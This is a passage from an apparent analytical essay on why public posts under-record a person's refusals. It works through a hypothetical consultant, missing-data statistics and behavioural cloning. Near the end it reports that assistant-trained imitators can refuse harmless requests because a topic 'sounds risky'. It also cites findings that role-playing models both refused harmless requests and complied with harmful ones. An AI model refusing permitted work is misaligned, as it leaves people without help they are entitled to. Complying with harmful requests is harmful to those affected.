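Nearly 16,000 researchers eventually signed, and over 80% of them pledged not to publish in Elsevier's journals. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) checked the later publications of about 1,000 of those in chemistry and psychology. Of the signatories they could identify who had published since, 38% had published with Elsevier. The authors caution that this may overstate the broken promises, because a co-author sometimes chooses the journal and some signatories may not have realised that Elsevier owned it. On the other hand, the figure leaves out papers that Elsevier's journals rejected. Either way, an imitator that took every signature literally would have been stricter than many of the signatories.

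Resignations come closest to showing how often people make their refusals public. For their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior officials who had left office during the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government publicly, clearly and by name between six months before leaving and two years after. By that standard, 8.7% of American resigners and 53.8% of British ones protested. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports these figures and a likely reason for the gap. In the United States, 3% of protesters later regained a post of equal or higher rank, compared with 20% of those who left quietly. In Britain the figures were 45.2% and 41.7%, so protesters there were not at a similar disadvantage.

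Some of the people who left quietly had no objection and were simply tired of Washington, so the 8.7% is not the share of refusals that became public. Others, like Dean Acheson, did object. He left Franklin Roosevelt's administration in 1933 over economic policy, and he told the president plainly that he disagreed but did not tell the newspapers. Time's review of the book described departing American officials as smiling and sending the president thank-you notes. This courtesy makes officials who objected look to the public as if they had agreed.

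Officials who publicly explained their resignations from the first Trump administration often used the language of morality (Clark, 2021). During Trump's second term, the campaign group CREW counted 72 officials who had publicly resigned after being asked to do something they thought illegal or contrary to their oath (*Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*). CREW drew on resignation letters, news reports and other public information, so its count leaves out anyone who resigned for the same reason and kept quiet. Shapiro doubts that principle is always the real motive, and quotes President Truman's opinion that Harold Ickes, who left Truman's cabinet on moral grounds, had wanted to be president himself.

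This kind of selection would mislead an imitator about which requests Ana refuses, as well as how many. Suppose 40 of her 400 refusals are on principle, and 6 of those become public. Of the other 360, which are over fees, dates, dull subjects and so on, only 2 become public. Refusals on principle are then 10% of all her refusals but 75% of the public ones. An imitator trained on these 8 examples might learn to turn down arms manufacturers but still agree to every unpaid talk.

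The premise that public posts show few refusals is weak for people who must answer requests in public. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often decline proposed features on a public page, where the request and the reply stay side by side. Recorded votes in legislatures list who voted no as well as who voted yes. The premise is also weaker for campaigners, whose refusals are part of their message, and for people who, like the British ministers, could protest without ruining their careers. Blocks are less useful to an imitator because other readers usually cannot see them and they do not show what the person objected to.

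No study appears to have measured what share of a person's refusals becomes public, so the 2% assumed for Ana could be several times too high or too low for a real consultant. At 0.5%, her record would contain 2 refusals among 182 traces, or 1.1%. At 10%, it would contain 40 among 220, or 18%, which is still less than half her true refusal rate of 40%.

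## What missing-data theory says can be recovered

An analyst who has only Ana's public record sees 8 refusals and 180 acceptances and wants to know how often she actually refuses. Survey researchers have the same problem when people skip questions about their income or drug use, and statisticians have spent fifty years working out when incomplete answers are enough. They call a quantity recoverable if, under stated assumptions, some method would estimate it correctly given enough of the incomplete data. Ana's refusal rate is not recoverable from her posts alone, but it may be with a few facts from elsewhere.

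### Three reasons for a blank

Ana's 1,000 requests could be laid out in a spreadsheet with one row each. The column for her answer would be filled in for the 188 requests that left a public trace and blank for the other 812. What an analyst can do with the spreadsheet depends on why the cells are blank. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) set out when analysts can safely ignore the process that causes the gaps, and statisticians have since used his ideas to sort missing data into three classes.

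Data are missing completely at random if whether a value is missing doesn't depend on any of the values, seen or unseen. Suppose Ana publishes every answer and a server fault then deletes 812 of them at random. About 40% of the remaining 188 would still be refusals, and the analyst could treat them as the full record of a year with fewer questions.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if whether a value is missing depends only on data the analyst can see. The name is misleading, because the blanks can follow a strict pattern. Suppose the spreadsheet also shows whether each request was personal, such as a favour for a friend, or professional. Ana declined 300 of 450 personal requests and 100 of 550 professional ones. Suppose also that 40% of her answers to professional requests become public and 4% of her answers to personal ones, whether she says yes or no. The public record then holds 220 professional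 answers, including 40 refusals, and 18 personal answers, including 12 refusals. Refusals make up 52 of these 238 answers, or 22%, far below her true refusal rate of 40%.

The analyst can correct this by estimating refusals separately for each type of request. Two-thirds of the recorded personal answers are refusals, and applying that rate to all 450 personal requests gives 300. The same calculation for professional requests gives 100, for the correct total of 400. Mohan and Pearl (2019), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, do the same for a school where older teenagers tend to conceal their weight. They estimate the obesity rate within each age group, then average the results in proportion to each group's true size, which is in the school's records.

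Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if, even after accounting for everything observed, whether a value is missing still depends on unseen values. Ana's original figures are an example, since 30% of her acceptances left a trace but only 2% of her refusals did. Separating personal from professional requests would not correct the imbalance, because within each type refusals would still be less likely than acceptances to leave a trace.

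These terms are less settled than textbooks suggest. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper never mentioned "missing completely at random". It paired "missing at random" (MAR) with a second condition, "observed at random", and the two together amount to the modern term. They also found statisticians using MAR in two senses, some for the blanks that actually occurred and others for every pattern of blanks that could have occurred. Daniel Heitjan called a data set with no gaps MAR because nothing was missing, while Peter Diggle said it was not MAR because the chance of a value going missing had depended on that value. The second sense is more useful for Ana because her habit of leaving refusals unannounced misleads readers, and one week in which every answer happened to become public would not change that habit.

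### The answer and the switch

Mohan and Pearl draw each class as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Ana's graph has three points. X is her answer. R is a switch that determines whether the answer enters the public record. The third point is what a reader sees, which is X if the switch is on and a blank if it is off. When data are missing completely at random, no arrow leads to R. Under MAR, arrows lead to R only from things the analyst can always see, such as the type of request. In Ana's case, an arrow runs from X to R because her answer affects whether it becomes public.

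Statisticians call this a self-censoring mechanism, or self-masking. *A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of smokers who do not report their smoking to an insurer and voters who will not tell a pollster whom they support. The term differs from the self-censorship that Das and Kramer measured on Facebook, which is a person's own decision to hold back a post. If a conference never names the speakers who turned it down, Ana's refusal goes missing because it was a refusal. That mechanism is self-censoring even though Ana has held nothing back. If she abandons drafts whenever she is tired, whatever they are about, she is holding back posts, but the mechanism is not self-censoring because what a draft says does not affect whether it goes missing.

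Mohan and Pearl give the example of an income survey in which the very rich and the very poor are reluctant to reply. They prove that without further assumptions, no method can recover the true distribution of incomes, even from infinitely many responses. The same is true whenever there is an arrow from X to R, meaning that a variable directly affects whether its own value is missing.

Two versions of Ana show why. The first declines only 43 requests in 1,000, and all her answers have the same 18.8% chance of becoming public. The second declines 400, with the usual trace rates of 2% for refusals and 30% for acceptances. On average, both produce 8 public refusals, 180 public acceptances and 812 blanks. Any estimation method has only these counts to work from, so it must give the same result for both women and be wrong about at least one. A larger sample would make the two records more alike,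 because chance differences would average out.

Researchers who want general guarantees still tend to exclude this case. Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data*, prove that analysts can learn the causal relationships among a set of variables from several kinds of incomplete data, including some MNAR data. One condition of the proof is that no variable directly causes its own missingness.

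### Blank cells and missing lines

A reader of Ana's posts is worse off than the analyst with the spreadsheet. The reader has no rows for the 812 untraced requests, not even blank ones, and so cannot tell whether there were 80 of them or 8,000. This loss of whole cases is called truncation. An astronomer surveying the sky with a weak telescope has the same problem, because stars too faint to see leave no gaps in the catalogue.

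For an outsider, then, public posts are mostly truncated data. Ana, or an assistant with access to her inbox, has the easier problem of blank cells. A few cases fall in between. If someone asks her a question under one of her posts and she never responds, everyone can see the request and that she didn't answer it. Her inbox is also truncated if the population of interest includes the tobacco companies that decided not to write to her.

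Truncation also removes information that might have helped fill the gaps. When a request leaves no trace, the sender, fee and date are lost along with the answer. Li, Miao and colleagues describe a method that uses several incomplete variables to help recover one another's missing values. They show that it fails if two variables always go missing together, because it needs some cases where one is known and the other is not.

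### From public odds to true odds

If the trace rates were known, the arithmetic would be easy. Let r be the share of refusals that leave a trace and a the share of acceptances that do (t_R and t_A in the earlier formula). The number of public refusals is r times the true number, so the true number is 8/r. In the same way, the true number of acceptances is 180/a. Dividing one by the other gives

true odds of refusing = public odds × a/r

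With Ana's rates, 8/0.02 is 400 and 180/0.30 is 600. The formula doesn't use the total number of requests, so it works even on a truncated record. Refusals can also differ in their chance of becoming public, since r is an average. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, start from the same step, dividing the recorded share of each outcome by the rate at which people report that outcome. They note that the data show the recorded share but generally not the reporting rate.

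The table shows how much depends on the ratio. The last two columns give the trace rates that would produce Ana's record if she had 1,000 requests.

| Ratio a/r | True odds of refusing | True refusal rate | Acceptances that leave a trace | Refusals that leave a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 180 | 4.3% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 40 to 180 | 18% | 22% | 4.4% |
| 15 | 120 to 180 | 40% | 30% | 2% |
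| 50 | 400 to 180 | 69% | 58% | 1.2% |

Ana's posts fit all four rows equally well. An analyst who takes the 4.3% at face value is assuming that the ratio is 1. The evidence on why refusals stay private makes that unlikely, but nobody has measured the ratio for people like Ana, so we can't tell from that evidence whether it is 5 or 50.

Even with the correct ratio, the analyst could recover only the total number of refusals. In the earlier example, 6 of the 8 public refusals were on principle. If the analyst counted each of those as 50 refusals, they would conclude that Ana declined 300 requests on principle, when the true figure was 40. To correct this, the analyst would need a separate trace rate for each kind of refusal.

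### Worst cases

An analyst who knows that Ana received 1,000 requests can set limits on her refusal rate without assuming anything about the trace rates. If she accepted all 812 untraced requests, she declined 8 of the 1,000, or 0.8%. If she declined all 812, she declined 820, or 82%. The economist Charles Manski developed this method, called partial identification, which replaces a single doubtful estimate with the full range of values the data allow.

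Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong derive the same limits for customer ratings, where people who had a very good or very bad experience are often the most likely to leave a review. For an answer with two possible values, the range is as wide as the share of missing cases, which is 81.2 percentage points for Ana. Narrowing the range requires a further assumption, because every value inside it fits the data.

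If we assume only that refusals are no more likely than acceptances to become public, the ratio a/r is at least 1 and the lower limit rises slightly, from 0.8% to 4.3%. An analyst who assumes the ratio is between 5 and 50 could narrow the range to between 18% and 69%, but all of that improvement would come from the analyst's opinion of the ratio.

An outsider who does not know the total number of requests cannot use even the widest limits. The 188 traces would look the same whether Ana had privately turned down a million requests or accepted a million, so they rule out only refusal rates of 0% and 100%.

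If her habits stayed the same, ten years of posts would still leave the worst-case limits at 0.8% and 82%. The usual margin of error around 4.3% would shrink from about 3 percentage points to about 1, so the analyst would be more confident of the wrong figure. The limits would narrow if she posted a larger share of her answers, because fewer of them would be unknown. If she doubled both trace rates, one year's record would contain 16 refusals and 360 acceptances, and the limits would tighten to 1.6% and 64%.

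### A shadow variable

With a shadow variable, we can recover Ana's refusal rate without knowing either trace rate. A shadow variable is known for every case and is related to the missing answer, but it is related to whether the answer is missing only through the answer itself. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, suggest that it may be a proxy for the missing value or an inaccurate measurement of it. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) gives the exact conditions under which a valid shadow variable allows full recovery.

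Suppose Ana's assistant sorts her incoming mail into personal and professional requests but never sees her replies. The assistant's log shows that 450 of the 1,000 requests, or 45%, were personal. In the public record, 6 of the 8 refusals were of personal requests (75%), as were 45 of the 180 acceptances (25%). Let p be her true refusal rate. The requests in the log are all either refusals or acceptances, so if the public examples of each are typical,

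0.45 = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p)

This simplifies to 0.20 = 0.50p, so p is 40%. Mixing water at 75 degrees with water at 25 degrees works the same way. If the mixture is at 45 degrees, 40% of it came from the hotter supply. Mohan and Pearl solve an equivalent pair of equations for a survey in which income, recorded only as high or low, affects whether people disclose it. Their shadow variable is whether each person has enough years of relevant work experience, which the survey records for everyone.

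The calculation depends on three conditions. Someone must have a complete log of the requests, but the log need not include the answers. Ana must refuse one type of request more often than the other, because otherwise the equation has no single solution. Finally, a refusal must be equally likely to become public whether the request was personal or professional, and the same must hold for acceptances.

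The result depends mostly on the third condition. Suppose the analyst instead assumes MAR, meaning that whether an answer becomes public depends on the type of request but not on the answer itself. The record contains 51 answers to personal requests, including 6 refusals, and 137 answers to professional ones, including 2 refusals. Scaling these up to 450 personal and 550 professional requests gives about 61 refusals, or 6%. The earlier calculation used the same log and posts but gave 40%.

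Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, so no statistical test could decide between them. Mohan and Pearl show that MAR is testable only if at least two variables have gaps, and here only the answer does. They conclude more generally that no algorithm can determine from the data alone whether a quantity is recoverable, so the analyst has to know something about how the gaps arose. In Ana's case that knowledge counts heavily against MAR because, even though every invitation was professional, a conference announces the speakers who accept and not those who decline.

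### How easily it goes wrong

The estimate of 40% rests on only 8 public refusals, 6 of them of personal requests. It would be 53% if 5 had been of personal requests, and 32% if 7 had been. This much variation would be normal. Even if every refusal has the same 2% chance of becoming public, a set of 8 will contain exactly 6 personal ones only 31% of the time. In 97% of cases the number will be between 4 and 8, which gives estimates from 80% down to 27%.

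More posts would help here. Ten years of records would contain about 80 public refusals, and most estimates would fall between roughly 34% and 50% if Ana's habits had not changed over that time. The extra posts are useful only because the analyst can compare them with the log.

A larger sample does not help if the type of request affects what becomes public. Suppose personal refusals have a 1% chance of becoming public, because Ana does not want to embarrass her friends, and professional refusals have a 5% chance. The record would then contain 3 personal refusals and 5 professional ones, still 8 in all. The equation would give an impossible refusal rate of 160%, so the analyst would know that something was wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues use the same idea as a formal test, rejecting the assumption if every solution requires a probability below 0 or above 1.

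But many violations give a plausible answer. If 7 of the 300 personal refusals and 1 of the 100 professional ones became public, for example, the estimate would be 32%. A sensible precaution is to check how much the estimate changes when the assumption is slightly wrong. If personal refusals could be anywhere from half to twice as likely as professional ones to become public, the same 6 out of 8 would be consistent with refusal rates from 33% to 57%. The range can only widen as the analyst allows larger violations. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong build a similar check into their method.

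*Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya, 2023) proposes testing the assumption with an experiment in which randomly chosen participants get an extra incentive to report their answers. In Ana's case, a coin toss could decide whether her assistant reminds her to post about a request. If the type of request also affected what she posted, the refusals she posted after a reminder would usually contain a different mix of types from those she posted unprompted. The test needs her cooperation, though, and someone who has that could instead ask her about a random sample of the 812 untraced requests.

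A shadow variable can also be valid but too weak to be useful. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The bank could not know whether the rejected applicants would have defaulted. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-authored, used the number of months at the current address as a shadow variable because it had almost no effect on whether the bank accepted someone. But it had almost no connection with default either. The earlier analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad one. According to Bücker, the data are roughly consistent with anything from 1.6 to 630,000 times.

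None of the 13 characteristics on the bank's scorecard would have worked. Bücker also found no suitable characteristic among six in 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club. This is a general problem, because a lender that scores applicants well uses whatever predicts default, so anything that predicts default also affects who gets a loan. The exceptions are characteristics that predict default in a way the score cannot use, such as a U-shaped relationship when the score can only follow a straight line.

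Bücker's proof is about selection by a score, so it applies to Ana only by analogy. Still, if she decides which refusals to mention by imagining what her clients will think, the features that best predict her refusals may also affect whether she posts. She is very likely to refuse a request from an arms manufacturer, and that refusal is also much more interesting to announce than a refusal to judge a school quiz. Details she wouldn't consider when posting, such as the length of the original email, are safer as shadow variables but probably reveal less about her answer.

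Deflections, which the yes-or-no table leaves out, also make the rates harder to recover. If Ana can accept, refuse or deflect, the analyst has two unknown shares to find, but a log with only two types of request supplies one equation. The log would need at least three types of request, and their mix would have to differ enough among the three kinds of answer. Otherwise the shadow variable can narrow the range of possible rates but not identify a single value.

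Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong accept ranges of this sort and use language models to narrow them. Many customers who leave no rating have still had a conversation with customer service, and a model can read it and judge, for example, whether the agent solved the problem. The judgement can be inaccurate and even biased, as long as it is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating, among customers with the same true rating. In an experiment based on real customer-service dialogues, this made the ranges about 89% narrower than the worst-case limits. Only someone who already has Ana's inbox could use a model to read her incoming requests in this way, because the public posts contain no text from the 812 requests.

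### What survives

Ana's posts may still reveal something about her refusals, even though her data are MNAR. MNAR covers every case that fits neither of the other two classes, and Mohan and Pearl show that it includes many cases in which some quantities, or even all of them, are recoverable.

Suppose that, unlike in the usual example, only the fee determines whether Ana's answer becomes public, because well-paid events advertise more. Suppose also that her accountant has lost the fees for a random third of the requests. Her answers are then MNAR, because whether they are missing depends on fees that are sometimes unknown. The analyst can still estimate her overall refusal rate. The requests where both the fee and the answer are known show how often she refuses at each fee, and the analyst can weight those rates by how common each fee is among all requests with a known fee. This works because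 her answer does not directly affect whether it becomes public.

Some information can be recovered even when the answer affects the chance of a trace. Suppose again that nothing else affects it. The public refusals are then a fair sample of all her refusals, and the public acceptances are a fair sample of all her acceptances. An outsider can therefore estimate what share of each is personal, and can also estimate the odds ratio, which measures how strongly refusal is related to the type of request. In the public record, the odds of refusal are 6 to 45 for personal requests and 2 to 135 for professional ones, a ratio of nine. Among all 1,000 requests, the odds are 300 to 150 and 100 to 450, which is also a ratio of nine. The trace rates cancel out, so an outsider could calculate the ratio without a log or the total number of requests.

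Someone building an imitator could therefore learn from the posts that Ana is more inclined to refuse personal requests than professional ones. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 8 refusals. One fewer personal refusal would reduce the ratio from 9 to 5, and one more would raise it to 21. The estimate also depends on the same assumption as the shadow variable, that the type of request has no separate effect on what becomes public.

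The ratio does not show how often she refuses either type. In the record, she declines 12% of personal requests and 1.5% of professional ones, but she actually declines 67% and 18%. Someone who used the record to predict her more likely answer would expect a yes to both types and be wrong about two-thirds of the personal requests.

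## What a model learns by copying posts

Premise 3 is that a system trained on a record like Ana's will refuse too rarely because the record has too few refusals, and that where the record is blank, the system's answers will come from elsewhere.

### What training rewards

Behavioural cloning means training a model to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Given a set of recorded situations x and responses a, training looks for the policy π with the lowest value of

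sum over the recorded pairs of log(1 / π(a | x))

The sum goes up whenever the model gives a low probability to something the person did, so the best policy is the one that makes the recorded responses most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language models learn from the same objective, where x is the text so far and a is the next word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning a model on someone's posts is therefore a kind of behavior cloning.

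Suppose for simplicity that Ana's 188 traces all answer the same request. If the model declines with probability q, the probability of her record is q⁸(1 − q)¹⁸⁰, which is highest when q is 8/188, or 4.3%.

The general result is similar. A response gets into the training data only if the person gives it and it then becomes public. Let π*(a | x) be the true probability of response a to request x, and t(a, x) the chance that this response leaves a trace. With enough data and a flexible enough model, cloning converges on

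π*(a | x) · t(a, x) / Σ π*(b | x) · t(b, x)

where the sum covers every response b that the person might give. This is because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Those frequencies are the true probabilities multiplied by the trace rates, then rescaled to add up to 1. With only two possible answers, this is the earlier formula for the share of refusals in the record, so for Ana it again gives 4.3%.

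If recording depends only on the request, every response to that request has the same trace rate, which cancels out of the formula. In the version of Ana's year where only the type of request affected what became public, a model that could tell personal requests from professional ones would learn her true refusal rates, 67% for personal requests and 18% for professional ones. It would not need the analyst's reweighting, because it answers one request at a time. Cloning can therefore work even when the record has too few refusals overall, but it goes wrong when the answer itself affects what becomes public, as it does in Ana's usual year.

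A builder who knew the trace rates could correct for this by weighting each public refusal 15 times as heavily as an acceptance in training, but few builders will know those rates.

The formula describes the result that training approaches, but training may stop before reaching it. A lightly fine-tuned model stays close to its base model, and a model that only receives Ana's posts in a prompt isn't trained on them. In both cases, the examples the model receives still lack her refusals, but the effect on its answers is harder to predict.

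### Requests that the record lacks

Some kinds of request never appear in the record. If no answer to a tobacco company has ever become public, the formula gives zero divided by zero. A model that always accepted tobacco work would have the same training loss as one that always declined it, so training doesn't favour either. If a tobacco company writes, the model will still answer, and its answer will depend on the base model and on how it generalises from other requests. Giving refusals more weight would not solve this, because there are no tobacco refusals to weight. The model might also decline work that Ana would gladly do.

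Many posts also have no request attached. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, a demonstration in the usual sense includes both what the expert encountered and what the expert did. A post such as "I'm speaking in Leeds on Friday" shows only what Ana did. It leaves out the organiser's email, the fee and the invitation she turned down for the same day. A model trained on such posts learns how Ana announces talks but not how she decides which ones to give. Most essays, articles and keynote speeches have the same limitation.

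A builder could use a language model to write a question that each post answers. That would put the training data in the right format, but every question would lead to an answer Ana chose to publish. The data would still lack the 392 refusals that left no trace, because there are no posts to base those questions on.

### Why held-out posts don't reveal the problem

Builders usually test a model by holding back some of the person's posts and measuring how well the model predicts them. This detects a model that has only memorised its training data, but it can't show whether the model has learned the person's refusals, because those are missing from the held-out posts too.

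The test can even favour the worse imitator. On traces with the same mix as Ana's, a model that declines 4.3% of requests has an average loss of 0.18 per answer (using natural logarithms), while a model that declines 40%, her true rate, has a loss of 0.53. A builder who had only the public posts would therefore choose the first model. On all 1,000 of her answers, however, the second model does better, with a loss of 0.67 compared with 1.29 for the first.

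If a kind of request is missing from the training posts, it will usually be missing from the held-out posts too, so the model's mistakes on it don't raise the loss. If the held-out posts are monologues, the test measures only how well the model can continue a monologue.

### When cloning works

Much of the theory of cloning comes from work on robots, cars and games, where researchers worried mostly about a different problem, that a learner's mistakes change the situations it meets next. A self-driving car that drifts towards the verge reaches positions that are missing from a good driver's recordings, and it makes further mistakes there. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

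*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. A learner that errs with probability ε in situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. In a ten-message negotiation, a 1% error rate could therefore lead to one expected mistake instead of 0.1. This is the worst case, but some problems reach it. Ana's double might agree to an introductory call with a client she would have turned away. When the client asks for a start date and a price, her record has no example of what to do, because she would never have got that far.

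Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. For Ana's double, this would mean asking Ana what she would have done, so public posts alone would not be enough.

Foster and colleagues argue that the worry about compounding errors is overstated. Earlier analyses added up the learner's errors step by step. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues instead consider the share of runs in which the learner departs from the expert at least once. That share is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, so drifting into unfamiliar situations adds no extra penalty. If the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range and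 the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse when tasks were longer. The results for generated text were broadly similar but less clear-cut.

This guarantee assumes that some setting of the model can represent the expert's policy, and that the data are complete runs of the expert's behaviour. Ana's public posts violate the second assumption. A model trained on her recorded answers is guaranteed to closely imitate an imaginary consultant who declines 4.3% of requests, and the imitation gets closer as the posts accumulate.

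Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, questioning the expert during training cannot improve on a complete set of recorded demonstrations. Ana's posts leave out most of her refusals, so a builder might still gain by asking her.

Later work found limits to these positive results. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can compound again when no available model can represent the expert exactly. Changes to the training method can reduce this, but there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can achieve. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that when the expert's behaviour is noisy, learning from recorded data alone becomes, in the worst case, exponentially harder as the task gets longer, whatever the method.

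When Ana declines a podcast because she is tired, her behaviour is noisy, but noise is a milder problem than missing refusals. If her tired days are rare and every answer is public, her usual answer will become clear after enough invitations. But more posts do not help if the same share of her refusals stays private.

### What the person knew

Cloning can fail even with a complete record if the person knew something that the model cannot see. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a learner that copies drivers from drone footage. The footage shows the position and speed of each car, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers also use. In a simplified version, the right action depends on the result of a coin toss, which drivers can work out from the tail light but the learner cannot work out from the footage.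 The drivers always act correctly and score 1, while a learner that perfectly reproduces how often they accelerate in each filmed situation scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning is valid if the learner sees everything the demonstrator's action depended on. They also give a less strict condition for successful imitation, which is exact when only the causal structure is known. The learner can lack some of the demonstrator's information, as long as what it sees accounts for every connection between the action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. If the tail light affected what drivers did but didn't otherwise affect their scores, the learner could ignore it.

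If Ana chooses between two equally good panels by tossing a coin, an imitator will often pick the other one, which does her no harm. If she turns down a podcast because a former employee has warned her about the host, an imitator that doesn't know this could accept and do real damage. Suppose she receives 100 podcast invitations with identical wording, accepts 50 from hosts she has heard good things about, and declines the rest. Even if every answer is public, a model that sees only the wording would learn to accept half of them and would agree with her 50% of the time, because the invitations don't contain her reasons.

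Someone who studied those 100 answers might conclude that Ana was inconsistent. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a medical example. Doctors choose different treatments because their patients' blood pressures differ, but the data set leaves out blood pressure, so the doctors seem to have different preferences.

Sometimes a learner can infer the information it is missing from what it can see. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns that the learner cannot hear. If the learner can see the cars in front, behind and to the side, it can infer whether a horn is sounding and match the driver perfectly. Without the side view, its score falls to 0.5. Similarly, an imitator with access to Ana's address book might be able to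 infer which hosts she trusts, but her public posts might thank a host without hinting at why she trusted them.

An expert who already sees the full situation also will not demonstrate the information-gathering that a less informed learner needs, as Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*. If Ana recognises most of the people who write to her, she seldom has to ask who is paying for an event. Her double would often need to ask, but has few examples to copy. Vuorio and colleagues' proposed solution involves inferring the expert's goals, which requires its own assumptions.

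### What copying does reproduce

Models are better at copying a person's manner. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. They gave the models five samples of an author's writing and a summary of what a new text should say. A program trained to judge whether two texts have the same author then compared each imitation with the author's own version.

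The program accepted about 95 to 97% of the imitated news articles and emails, but only 50 to 66% of the forum posts and 17 to 21% of the blogs. Four models were also tested without any writing samples, and the program still accepted 93 to 94% of their news articles, so most of that success did not depend on learning the author's style. The samples helped more with emails, where the rate without them was about 85%. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten had little effect.

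The model took its content from the summary, so the study measured how well it imitated a person's voice, not their decisions. Under this design, a model would write a refusal in Ana's style only if someone had put in the summary that she was declining.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on writing replies to real posts as particular users would, without being told what to say. The posts came from X, Reddit and Bluesky, though each Bluesky "user" was a cluster of similar accounts. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. The best methods reduced this to 70 to 80%, while guessing would give 50%. Adding ten of the user's own replies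 to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and retrieving relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Descriptions of the user made little difference, and fine-tuning had mixed effects.

As the replies became harder to detect, they also moved further from what the user had said. On a scale where 1 means the same content, median similarity fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. Pagan and colleagues also had the models write 20 replies to each post. The reply that seemed most human was the closest in meaning to the real reply only 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The researchers suggest that similarity was low partly because the models did not see the whole conversation, another case of hidden context.

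Similarity of this kind is a poor measure of whether a model made the right decision. "I'd love to speak in May" and "I'd love to speak in May, but I can't" share most of their words, although one is an acceptance and the other a refusal.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, gave a model three posts on X with one user's replies, then asked it to answer a fourth post as that user. They compared a prompted version of the model with versions fine-tuned on 5,000 examples each in English and German. In English, the fine-tuned model's replies were closer to the human ones in how they clustered by meaning (0.96, against 0.90 for the prompted model, where 1 is a perfect match). They were also harder to detect. The best classifier scored 0.64 at identifying them and 0.80 at identifying prompted replies, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases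 and false alarms.

These comparisons averaged over many users, so a model could do well on them while giving every user a reply that suited someone else. Münker and colleagues wanted the model to learn general styles rather than individual habits, so they removed the most frequent repliers and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may sound more like the people they copy. But a better voice would not add refusals to the training data. If Ana's double wrongly agreed to a request, a more convincing voice would make the mistake harder for a client to notice.

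### What fills the gaps

The base model's habits fill the gaps in Ana's record, and some of those habits come from pretraining on text by a vast number of writers. Much of that text is also public, so it probably contains few of the polite private refusals that are missing from Ana's posts. Novels, plays and anonymous forums contain many refusals, but these may not resemble hers.

Developers then train most models to be assistants, rewarding helpful answers and teaching the models to decline harmful requests. This can make Ana's double too compliant, because most of what she turns down is harmless, such as unpaid talks, introductory calls and requests for comments on drafts, and a helpful assistant would agree to all of these. The training can also make her double refuse requests she would accept. She might happily discuss a client's legal dispute in general terms, while her double refuses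 because the subject sounds risky.

Some of these habits appear in the studies of style. Pagan and colleagues found that models with assistant-style training were easier to detect than base models. In the experiment by Münker and colleagues, the prompted model's replies expressed positive emotions more often than the human replies did.

The model's own habits can also return during a conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, asked seven models to play fictional characters, such as a vampire, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually drifted out of character, and their answers became more like those they gave without an assigned character. They drifted further when the user gave them ordinary tasks than when the user asked about the character. The conversations were well within the length each model could handle, so the drift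 was not caused by running out of room for the instructions.

At the start of these conversations, the models playing characters complied with more harmful requests than the plain assistant did, but also refused more harmless ones. An imitator's refusals may therefore change simply because it is playing a role, not because of anything it learned about the person. The evidence is indirect, because the characters were fictional and very few real conversations last 100 rounds. But in a long exchange with a client, Ana's double could plausibly start out answering as her and end up answering as an assistant.

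### Guessing from similar people

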